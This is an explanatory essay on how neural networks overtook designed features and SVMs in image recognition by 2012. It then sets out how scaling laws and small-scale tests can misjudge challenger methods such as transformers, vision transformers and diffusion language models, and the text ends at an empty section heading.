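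Neural networks had led at recognising handwritten digits for most of the 14 years before 2012, so their success that year was not simply a case of an inferior technology suddenly overtaking a superior one. They had trailed at the task most of the field cared about, recognising objects in photographs, where researchers had few labelled examples to train them on.

### Three ways to classify a picture

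A neural network that classifies pictures takes the brightness of each pixel as its input. Each of its *units* multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple curve. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a score for each category. To train the network on labelled pictures, researchers use *backpropagation* to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error.

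A *convolutional* network also has some knowledge of images built into its design. It slides small filters, often five pixels square, across the whole picture, so the same few weights can detect a stroke wherever it appears. It then lowers the resolution and uses more filters to detect larger patterns.

A *support vector machine* (SVM), the main kind of *kernel method*, compares a new picture with stored training pictures. For two categories, a common version calculates:

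score = Σ *aᵢ* × (new picture · stored picture *i*)^*d* + *b*

The dot means multiplying the two pictures pixel by pixel and adding up the products, which measures how similar they are. A positive score indicates one category and a negative score the other. Training picks out the stored pictures that matter, called support vectors, and sets their weights *aᵢ* so that the boundary between the categories is as far as possible from the examples on either side. This optimization problem has a single best solution. Neural networks, by contrast, had a reputation for needing "arcane black magic" (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*).

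The third approach uses *designed features*, which means that a programmer decides what to measure. A popular set called SIFT records the directions of edges in small patches of the picture. The program sorts the patches into types, counts the types in each region and passes the counts to a classifier, often an SVM. Photograph recognition therefore usually combined the two older methods. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, complained that most of the design effort went into the features and that this work had to be redone for every new problem.

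Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks, pointed out in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009) that they resemble the SIFT pipeline. Both filter the picture, transform the results, combine neighbouring values and repeat. The main difference is that a programmer chooses SIFT's filters, while a convolutional network learns its filters during training.

### Handwritten digits

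MNIST, the standard test for recognizing handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The table shows the lowest error rate achieved by the end of each year, from the list in *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges).

| Year | Best SVM | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.80% | 0.70% |
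| 2002 | 0.56% | 0.70% |
| 2003 | 0.56% | 0.40% |
| 2006 | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| 2010 | 0.56% | 0.35% |
| 2011 | 0.56% | 0.27% |

The SVM was the challenger on this task. A small convolutional network called LeNet-1 had long been the best at reading digits, and researchers developed SVMs and two other methods partly to beat it. The new methods outperformed LeNet-1, which prompted LeCun's group to build the larger LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. SVMs regained the lead in 2002 but lost it a year later, when Simard and colleagues trained a convolutional network on digits they had warped to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand.

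Some of these leads are too small to mean much. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in their 1998 error rates at about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as that year's gap. The improvement from 0.40 to 0.39 percent is one test image out of 10,000. Deng (2012), in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*, counted 68 methods on the list. With so many attempts at the same test images, the best scores are probably partly luck. But by 2011 the best network made fewer than half as many errors as the best SVM, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

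The SVM's performance was impressive because it used no built-in knowledge of images. It would have done just as well if the pixels of every picture had been shuffled in the same way. But a standard SVM needed about 14 million multiplications to read a digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. A compressed version needed only 60 percent more than LeNet-5, with an error rate of 1.1 percent.

### Photographs of objects

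Networks also did well on photographs when they had enough examples. NORB is a set of photographs of toys taken from many angles. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, gives error rates of 6.0 percent for a convolutional network and 11.6 percent for an SVM on the smaller version of NORB. On the larger version, which has cluttered backgrounds, the error rates were 7.8 percent for the network and 43.3 percent for the SVM.

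By contrast, a convolutional network did much worse than a pipeline of SIFT features and an SVM on Caltech-101, a collection of web pictures in 101 categories with only 30 training pictures each. The pipeline identified 64.6 percent correctly in 2006, while LeCun's slides give 20 percent for the network in 2008 and 29.0 percent in 2009. The usual explanation was that the network had far too many weights to learn from so few labelled pictures.

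LeCun's group then tested the network's ingredients one at a time. They added *rectification*, a single line of arithmetic that removed the minus signs from the filters' responses, and a step that evened out local contrast. Together these raised a two-stage network's accuracy from 29.7 to 64.7 percent without any extra data. Rectification alone raised it to 59.5 percent, probably because positive and negative responses had been cancelling each other out when the network averaged them. Much of the gap that a forecaster would have measured early in 2009 was therefore due to the lack of rectification.

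The same experiments cast doubt on Caltech-101 as a test of learning. Filters made of random numbers, with only the final classifier trained, scored 62.9 percent. Learned filters scored less than two points higher, so the test could hardly show the main advantage claimed for neural networks, that they learn useful filters from data.

The designed features kept improving too. By 2010 a system that combined SIFT with a newer method of encoding image patches had passed 75 percent accuracy, according to NYU's page on LeCun's object-recognition work. Networks had caught up with the designed-feature systems of 2006 but were still about ten percentage points behind this newer one.

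PASCAL VOC, another leading test, included finding objects in everyday scenes. Neural networks had little success on it before 2012. They took the lead only after researchers adapted that year's ImageNet winner to the task.

### Cheques, grants and a few laboratories

Reading cheques was a niche for neural networks because banks did not need a machine that could read every cheque. They considered one worth buying if it could read half of them, misread no more than about 1 percent and pass the rest to clerks. LeCun and colleagues built such a machine around a neural network called LeNet-5. On 646 printed business cheques, it read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. Their previous system had read 68 percent correctly at the same error rate. NCR, which makes equipment for banks, included the LeNet-5 system in its products, and American banks began using it in June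 1996. By 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day.

Cheque reading was a sound niche by the standards described earlier, because the banks were paying for performance they could already use. It also showed that convolutional networks worked outside the laboratory. But it did little to bring them closer to recognising photographs, because scanning more cheques did not produce labelled photographs to train on.

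Research grants supported the more speculative work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a Swiss government commission gave some support to Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber calls the other three "CIFAR-funded collaborators" and complains that they fail to credit earlier researchers such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a working method for training deep networks in 1965 and described one with eight layers in 1971. If the technology dates from 1965, it took nearly half a century to overtake other methods at recognising photographs, far longer than most niches or sponsors would last.

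### Labelled images, graphics processors and training methods

Neural networks needed several complements before they could do well on photographs, starting with labelled data. Until the late 2000s, most labelled collections held tens of thousands of images. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and others published in 2009, eventually grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, labelled by people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. ImageNet's annual contest, which began in 2010, used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. That is roughly 1,200 training images per category, or 40 times as many as in Caltech-101.

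Networks also needed far more computation than ordinary processors could provide. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, carry out many simple calculations at once, and a neural network consists mostly of such calculations. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2009 that GPUs could train deep networks many times faster than ordinary processors.

Schmidhuber's laboratory then used the extra speed to train a much larger network. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan and colleagues, 2010) describes a plain network with no convolution, trained by ordinary backpropagation on warped digits. The network had about 12 million weights, nearly 20 times as many as the plain network Simard and colleagues had tested in 2003, and it cut the error rate from 0.70 to 0.35 percent. Training such a large network on an ordinary processor was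 "next to impossible" at the time, according to the paper.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), the laboratory reduced the error rate to 0.31 percent by averaging several networks. Later that year, a committee of convolutional networks reached 0.27 percent. In early 2012 the laboratory's networks also set records for Chinese characters, traffic signs and small colour photographs.

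Three changes in training methods made larger networks practical.

- **Rectified units.** The older units used an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so a unit on the flat part barely responds to changes in its weights and learns slowly. A rectified unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. In one test, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network of rectified units reached a given training error six times as fast. This is a different benefit from the one on Caltech-101, where the difficulty was generalising from a few pictures.
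- **Better starting weights.** If the initial weights are too small, the training signal fades, and if they are too large, the S-shaped units start on the flat part of the curve. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues were already scaling the starting weights to the number of inputs. Krizhevsky and colleagues used small random weights and added a constant to some units' inputs, so that the rectified units would begin with positive values.
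- **Dropout.** During training, the program switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each example. Units then can't rely on particular partners, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training pictures. Dropout roughly doubles the number of training steps.

Many of the networks' supporters were right about the technology but partly wrong about what was holding it back. From about 2006 they concentrated on *unsupervised pre-training*, in which each layer first learns from unlabelled pictures, and expected it to be decisive. LeCun's 2008 slides present it as necessary. But in November 2011 his group wrote *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, not released until 2016), which noted recent evidence that pre-training added little once a network had the right kind of units.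 The 2012 winner did not use pre-training, although its designers still expected it to help in future.

### The 2012 contest

AlexNet, the network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. LeNet-5 had taken two to three days on a single processor in the 1990s, so AlexNet took only about twice as long to train despite needing far more computation.

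The runner-up averaged several classifiers trained on *Fisher vectors*, which summarise how the patches in a picture differ from a statistical model of typical patches. It was a refined version of the designed-feature pipeline and close to the best that approach had achieved.

The winning error rate of 15.3 percent somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's pictures gave an error rate of 16.4 percent, and a single network had 18.2 percent. Even the single network made about 30 percent fewer errors than the runner-up.

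Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of smaller design choices. Spreading a larger network over two graphics cards reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a step that adjusted brightness reduced it by another 1.2. Overlapping the areas that the network combined reduced it by 0.3. Together these choices account for about a quarter of the lead over the runner-up, so the result did not depend on them.

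The table compares the tasks by the number of labelled pictures available.

| Test | Training pictures per category | Neural network's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2003 | 6,000 | 0.4% | 0.56% |
| Caltech-101, early 2009 | 30 | 71.0% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 1,200 | 15.3% | 26.2% |

The tests differ in many other ways, and the Caltech-101 network lacked rectification. But NORB fits the same pattern, as does a 1998 experiment by LeCun and colleagues, in which LeNet-5's error rate fell as its training set grew from 15,000 digits to 30,000 and then 60,000.

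### What a forecaster could have known in 2005

A forecaster in 2005 had good reasons to take neural networks seriously. They held the record for recognizing handwritten digits, they had beaten SVMs on photographs of toys, and banks were using them every day. LeCun and colleagues had predicted in 1998 that the networks' advantage would grow as training sets got larger. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had also become about 30 times faster in eight years, a gain of more than 50 percent a year.

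Neural networks were out of favour in 2000, even though they held the record on the most widely used test. That year the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, observed that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that mentioned SVMs were more likely. Someone who judged the technology by its popularity would have dismissed it.

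In 2005, nobody could have predicted when neural networks would overtake designed features on photographs. The main missing complement was a very large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet was still four years away. The most useful forecast would have been that networks would probably overtake designed features if someone labelled enough pictures and computers became fast enough to train on them. A forecaster could then have watched for a large labelled collection to appear.

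### What a forecaster could have known in 2010

By the end of 2010 much of that condition had been met. ImageNet existed and had an annual contest. Researchers had shown that GPUs could train much larger neural networks and that rectification removed most of their earlier deficit on Caltech-101. Neural networks were also beginning to replace one component of speech recognisers.

Designed features still led by about ten points on Caltech-101 and had won the first ImageNet contest, with an error rate of 28.2 percent. Many vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy problem, and success on its small grey digits might not carry over to photographs. Even so, a forecaster who started from the one-in-three success rate in the previous section could have justified raising the odds that networks would overtake designed features within ten years to at least even. The ImageNet contest was an obvious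 test, because it offered the kind of data on which networks had done well.

Several groups read these signals correctly. Schmidhuber's laboratory committed to large networks and GPUs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues applied the same combination to ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li saw that small image collections were limiting the field, but her work did not depend on neural networks succeeding, since more pictures would help any method that learned from examples. The confidence of these groups was weak evidence that neural networks would overtake other methods, because supporters of Josephson computers and bubble memory had also been confident and were wrong. The groups' results on other tasks were much stronger evidence.

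### What a trend line would have said

Trend lines would have been little help in predicting that neural networks would overtake SVMs. On MNIST, the best SVM's error rate fell by about 9 percent a year between 1998 and 2002, while the best network's did not fall. Extending those lines would have given SVMs a growing lead, but networks went ahead in 2003.

On Caltech-101, the network's error rate fell from 80 percent in 2008 to about 35 percent in 2009, while the incumbent's fell from 35 to 25 percent over four years. Nearly all of the network's improvement came from a one-time correction, so these trends were useless for predicting when it would catch up. Extrapolating them would have put the network level with the incumbent within about six months of reaching 35 percent.

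Neural networks had no competitive result on ImageNet before 2012, so they had no trend there to extend. An analyst could only extend the incumbent's trend and measure afterwards how far the new result departed from it. AI Impacts did this in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, using AlexNet's 16.4 percent error rate. It found that AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal.

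These estimates rest on only two earlier contests, and choosing different points changes them greatly. The 2012 runner-up, with an error rate of 26.2 percent, was only slightly better than the 2010 winner. Assuming the contests were equally hard, a logarithmic trend through those two results improves by less than 4 percent a year and puts the network about 13 years ahead. On that reading, designed features had almost stopped improving by the time networks passed them.

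### Hardware, scale and neglect

One explanation for why neural networks took until 2012 to succeed is luck with hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, without being better than the alternatives. She warns that the same process can make good ideas look like failures. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) counts the success of neural networks on GPUs as an example of the hardware lottery.

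Hardware had a large effect on when neural networks overtook other methods. If a GPU trained networks 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor, ordinary processors would have needed another eight years to match it at the rate of progress that Simard and colleagues reported. At that ratio, the 2012 network would have taken more than five months to train on an ordinary processor instead of five or six days on GPUs, too long for researchers to try many designs. People who wanted better video games paid for the chips' development, so a forecast based only on the networks' own progress would not have included it.

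But hardware luck explains when neural networks overtook hand-designed features better than it explains why they did. Convolutional networks had already beaten SVMs at recognizing digits and toys using ordinary processors. Hooker's argument would apply more fully if hand-designed features would have won on some other kind of chip, and there is little evidence that they would have.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gives a more general explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Krizhevsky and colleagues make much the same argument about vision in a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, where they write that hand-engineered methods "do not scale as well" as general learning procedures. The plain network of 2010 fits this account well, since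 it outperformed more elaborate designs mainly by being larger.

Generality alone was not enough, however. The SVM was the more general method, since it had no built-in assumptions about images, while convolutional networks were designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. Even the plain network relied on training digits that had been warped to reflect how people write. Neural networks differed in that they kept improving with more data and computation, at a cost researchers could afford. A forecaster could have tested this by training each method on successively larger sets, as LeCun and colleagues had done with LeNet-5.

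The last explanation is that researchers neglected neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, offered no insight into how to design a vision system. This rejection and the pattern at NIPS suggest that reviewers discouraged people from working on networks. Simard and colleagues thought that convolutional networks were also unpopular with engineers because they were complicated to program.

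Neglect probably delayed the crossover, though it is hard to say by how much. The NIPS correlation does not prove prejudice, since papers on neural networks may have been weaker on average. Until 2009 the sceptics also had evidence, because networks scored less than half as much as designed features on Caltech-101. With more favourable reviewers, someone might have discovered the value of rectification sooner, but researchers would still have lacked a million labelled photographs. Of the three explanations, the joint arrival of data and computation best explains the timing, and the way networks scaled best explains the result.

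Neural networks have since come into fashion. According to The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, it is now difficult to publish anything unrelated to them. If so, published results will understate the promise of today's alternatives, as they once understated that of neural networks.

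## Why a better AI method can look worse in small experiments

Neural networks did worse than designed features on a small collection of labelled photographs and better on a large one. Language model researchers face a similar problem because they test most new ideas on small models and can afford very few tests on large ones. A new method that improves more with size than the existing one may do worse in every test they run, and nobody will then pay for the larger test in which it would do better.

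### How much more compute the challenger needs

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how an AI model's error falls as training compute, data or model size grows. For training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, the usual form is:

error = floor + *A* × compute^(−*α*)

For language models, the error is the *loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent. Nobody can fully predict what a person will write, so the loss has a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The loss above that floor is the *reducible error*, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls as compute grows. If *α* is 0.07, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible error by 15 percent.

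Suppose that two methods have the same floor. At some level of compute the challenger's reducible error is *r* times the incumbent's, but its exponent is larger by *d*. If both then get *m* times as much compute, the ratio of their reducible errors falls from *r* to *r* × *m*^(−*d*). They draw level when *m*^*d* equals *r*, so:

growth in compute needed = *r*^(1/*d*)

| Challenger's advantage in exponent (*d*) | Challenger starts 10% worse | Challenger starts 20% worse |
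|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14,000 times | 83 million times |
| 0.02 | 117 times | 9,100 times |
| 0.04 | 11 times | 95 times |

Taking logarithms gives ln *r* / *d*, the earlier formula for a crossover date with the logarithm of compute in place of years. To convert this to years, a forecaster needs the growth rate of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses a rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, compute takes about three and a half years to grow 117-fold and six and a half to grow 9,100-fold.

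A researcher would have good reasons to reject this challenger. If the incumbent's exponent is 0.07, a 10 percent handicap means the incumbent could match the challenger with about a quarter of the compute. With *d* at 0.02, the challenger would still be 5 percent behind in a test with ten times as much compute.

### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in the history of language models, mainly in the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer, the design behind today's dominant language models, lets each word draw directly on earlier ones. Ho and others had estimated that better algorithms let a developer in 2023 reach the same loss with 1/22,000 of the compute needed in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

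They began by removing improvements one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate estimates. The total was still under 100 when they included published estimates for better data and other inventions they had not tested.

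They then trained transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million. With the floor set at 1.9, the transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. On the fitted lines, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring its reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the gap is about 77-fold. A transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements helped by about the same factor at every size.

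Extending the lines to the compute levels of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the table are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second row concerns how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of any increase in compute into a larger model, but in 2022 other researchers found that model and data should grow at the same rate. Following the old advice wastes more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from published formulas, and they acknowledge that many developers may not have followed the advice.

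Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement *scale-dependent* if it lowers the loss by more, compared with older algorithms, as compute increases. The improvements in the first two rows of the table are scale-dependent and make up 88 percent of the total.

The transformer outperformed the LSTM throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. At 10^16 operations, where the fit begins, the LSTM's reducible error was already about 20 percent higher. The two fitted lines would cross near 10^13 operations, a thousandth of that, where there is no data. A small test would therefore have picked the right winner but greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse at small scales but better at large ones. Diffusion language models, which the next section discusses, are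 one candidate.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. Suppose each model in a series of *mixture-of-experts* transformers, which run only part of the network on each word, is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero. This dependence on the baseline also complicates estimates of how much progress research yields.

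### How far to trust the LSTM result

Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent. They tried eight *learning rates*, which control how much each training step changes the weights, at each of 11 sizes. These trial runs used only 5 percent of the usual data. They also found very little published research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers.

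The extrapolation spans a factor of tens of thousands in training operations. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per word fragment, while the 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10^22. If the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller, and the loss at 10^16 operations stays as measured, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of 3,360 times.

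The result also applies only to the kind of LSTM available before transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern redesign, the xLSTM, with transformers in 672 training runs at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had the lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. However, both networks used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM, which may have put the transformers at a disadvantage. Even so, a poor exponent for one design is weak evidence against later designs in the same family.

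### Two reversals, and what better tuning did to them

In machine translation, the ranking did reverse as the training data grew. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares a neural system with an older phrase-based one, both trained on increasing amounts of English and Spanish text. The phrase-based system builds translations from short phrases. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

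| English words in training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural translation system overtook the older system at about 15 million words of training data. With the smallest training set, it wrote fluent Spanish that was unrelated to the English text.

Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the neural system had failed on small data because its settings suited large data. They repeated the comparison, translating from German to English. With the old settings, the neural system scored 0.0 on 100,000 words of training text, against 15.9 for the phrase-based system, and it was still slightly behind on 3.2 million words. They then gave it a smaller vocabulary, much more dropout and a newer network design, among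 other changes. It scored 16.6 on 100,000 words and beat the phrase-based system at every size they tried.

The crossover therefore moved from above 3.2 million words to 100,000 or fewer. Tuning explains only part of this change, because the neural system also gained several newer techniques while the phrase-based one kept a standard setup. But a forecaster who had assumed that neural translation would always need 15 million words to overtake would have been badly wrong about languages with little translated text.

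Vision transformers had a similar early handicap. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer has to learn from its training pictures how neighbouring patches are related. With 9 million pictures, one vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of compute. With 90 million or more, it did better. When trained on all 303 million pictures in Google's collection, vision transformers needed only a quarter to a half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids of the two designs were slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this lead disappeared in larger models.

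In this case, correcting the comparison helped the older method, convolutional networks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues objected that many studies had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, usually the original ResNet design. They trained a newer convolutional design on about 4 billion pictures, and it reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 processor-core hours of initial training. The vision transformers they compared it with had reached 90.2 to 90.45 percent after an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 hours. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reported that a modernized convolutional network could compete with leading vision transformers.

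The comparison by Smith and colleagues somewhat favours their own network, which they had optimized for the processors they used. It still casts doubt on whether vision transformers have a lasting advantage in accuracy for a given amount of compute. Vision transformers did worse on small datasets, but on larger ones they seem to match a strong incumbent rather than overtake it.

### Small tests can also flatter a new method

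Researchers can make the opposite mistake and adopt a method whose benefit shrinks as models grow. Developers of several *optimizers*, the rules for changing a network's weights at each training step, had claimed to train models twice as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW setup could double its speed, so many of those claims may reflect comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

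A change that improves small models can make larger ones worse. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, describes a package of changes that improved small language models but made models worse when training used more than about 2 to 3 × 10^20 operations. Xiao could not explain why. Scaling laws fitted to ten smaller models, five with the changes and five without, all trained with at most 4 × 10^19 operations, put the crossover at 4 to 5 × 10^21 operations, more than ten times the actual figure.

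Such reversals may still be the exception. *DataDecide* (2025) ranked sets of training data by how well small models trained on them performed, and the ranking at a single small size was usually a good guide to the ranking for larger models. Eight methods of extrapolating scaling laws were no more efficient at predicting it. This is a reason to assume at first that a small test is right, although rankings of new network designs might change with scale more often than rankings of training data do.

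### A test protocol

1. Train both methods on the same data at three or more widely separated sizes, and keep the largest out of the fit as a check. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters to compare two versions of the transformer. If data grows in step with model size, that range covers about a thousandfold increase in compute.

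2. Tune both methods equally hard at every size, and compare them only at the end of training. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, and got an accurate one only with 256. This is affordable because small runs are so cheap. One run with a billion parameters costs as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can flip during a run, so half-finished runs are a poor guide.

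3. Fit an exponent to each method and calculate the crossover at both ends of the error range. If *d* is 0.02 plus or minus 0.005, a challenger that starts 10 percent behind needs between 45 and 575 times as much compute. If the range for *d* includes zero, the data cannot show that a crossover is coming.

4. Repeat the fit with other reasonable formulas. Lourie and colleagues found that one version of the transformer eventually won if each had its own floor, and the other if they shared one. In *Skaling* (2026), a standard formula mispredicted the loss of expensive runs by about 2.3 percent on average, and a new one by 0.6 percent. At a loss of 2.9 with a floor of 1.9, a 10 percent handicap in reducible error is only about 3.4 percent of the total, so the choice of formula can decide the result.

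5. Extrapolate to about ten times the compute of the largest run, then train both methods again at that scale. The fitted laws of Lourie and colleagues held up on a model eight times as large as any in the fit, or about 60 times the compute, but only after very thorough tuning. One of Xiao's failed before reaching ten times. A challenger that starts 10 percent behind with a *d* of 0.02 should be about 5 percent behind after the first tenfold step and almost level after the second. A funder can therefore pay for one step at a time, and stop if the gap does not shrink as predicted.

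## AI methods that now trail the dominant language models

Nearly all leading language models are transformers that generate text *autoregressively*, which means they predict one *token* (a word or piece of a word), add it to the text, and then predict the next. During training, the model predicts every token in a passage from the tokens before it, and a transformer can make all these predictions in parallel. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) attributes much of the method's success at scale to this parallel training.

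The dominant language models have three well-known weaknesses, each of which gives competing methods a chance to do better. They generate text in sequence, however many processors are available. Their attention layers need more computation as the text gets longer, and they need far more training text than any person ever reads. The companies with the best models publish little about their designs, so some of those models may already include parts of the competing methods.

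### Writing by filling in blanks

*Diffusion language models* can generate tokens in any order instead of strictly left to right. In the most common version, masked diffusion, the training program picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 and replaces that share of a passage's tokens with blanks. The model then predicts the missing tokens from the text on both sides. To write, it starts with a row of blanks, fills in the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats until no blanks are left. If it fills in eight tokens at a time, a 256-token answer takes 32 steps instead of 256.

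Diffusion models need more compute to train because of their flexibility. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest two reasons in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. An ordinary model is trained only to predict the next token, while a diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens in any order. A diffusion model also learns only from the tokens that are blanked out, which on average are half of the total.

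The most quoted estimate is that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary one to reach the same loss when each sees its training text only once. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this figure in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The table gives their results at 10^20 operations.

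| Diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring method | 17.8 times |
| The same model, new scoring method | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, cheaper network | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, cheaper network | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, cheaper network | 3.0 times |

The older method scored the model on filling in blanks in random order, which it never does when it writes. Scoring it in the order it uses to write closed over a quarter of the performance gap without changing the model. The rest of the improvement came from a different design, *block diffusion*, which writes blocks of text from left to right and fills in the blanks within each block. The more efficient network uses separate layers for the finished text and the unfinished block.

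Block diffusion is a hybrid of diffusion and ordinary language models. With a block size of one, it would write in the same way as an ordinary model, so the versions that trail ordinary models least are the ones most like them. Those versions also lose some of diffusion's main advantage, since a model with blocks of four can write at most four tokens per step.

### No crossover in sight on fresh text

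In these experiments the diffusion model's loss falls only slightly faster with compute than the ordinary model's, so scale does little to close the gap. Wang and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.0618 for ordinary models and 0.0659 for diffusion over the whole text. At 10^20 operations the diffusion model's loss is 17 percent higher. By the formula in the previous section, compute would have to grow by a factor of 1.17^(1/0.0041), or more than 10^16, for the diffusion model to catch up. That estimate is unreliable, because the models covered only a 17-fold range of compute and a tiny change in either exponent would change it enormously. For practical purposes the two lines are parallel, like those for the three sizes of disk drive.

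Extending the trend in the handicap itself would give a poor forecast. The handicap fell from 64 times in May 2023 to 7.8 in October 2026, halving about every 13 months, and at that rate it would reach 1 in early 2030. But the first figure, an estimate that Dieleman cites, is for *continuous* diffusion, which adds noise to numerical representations of words instead of blanking them out. Some of the fall also came from better scoring, and some from borrowing the incumbent's left-to-right order.

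Other kinds of noise might do better. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that replacing tokens with random ones scaled slightly better than blanking them out, and suggested that such models could eventually outperform ordinary ones at larger scale. But the largest model in its scaling laws had 570 million parameters, and nobody has yet shown this happening.

### When the same text is used many times

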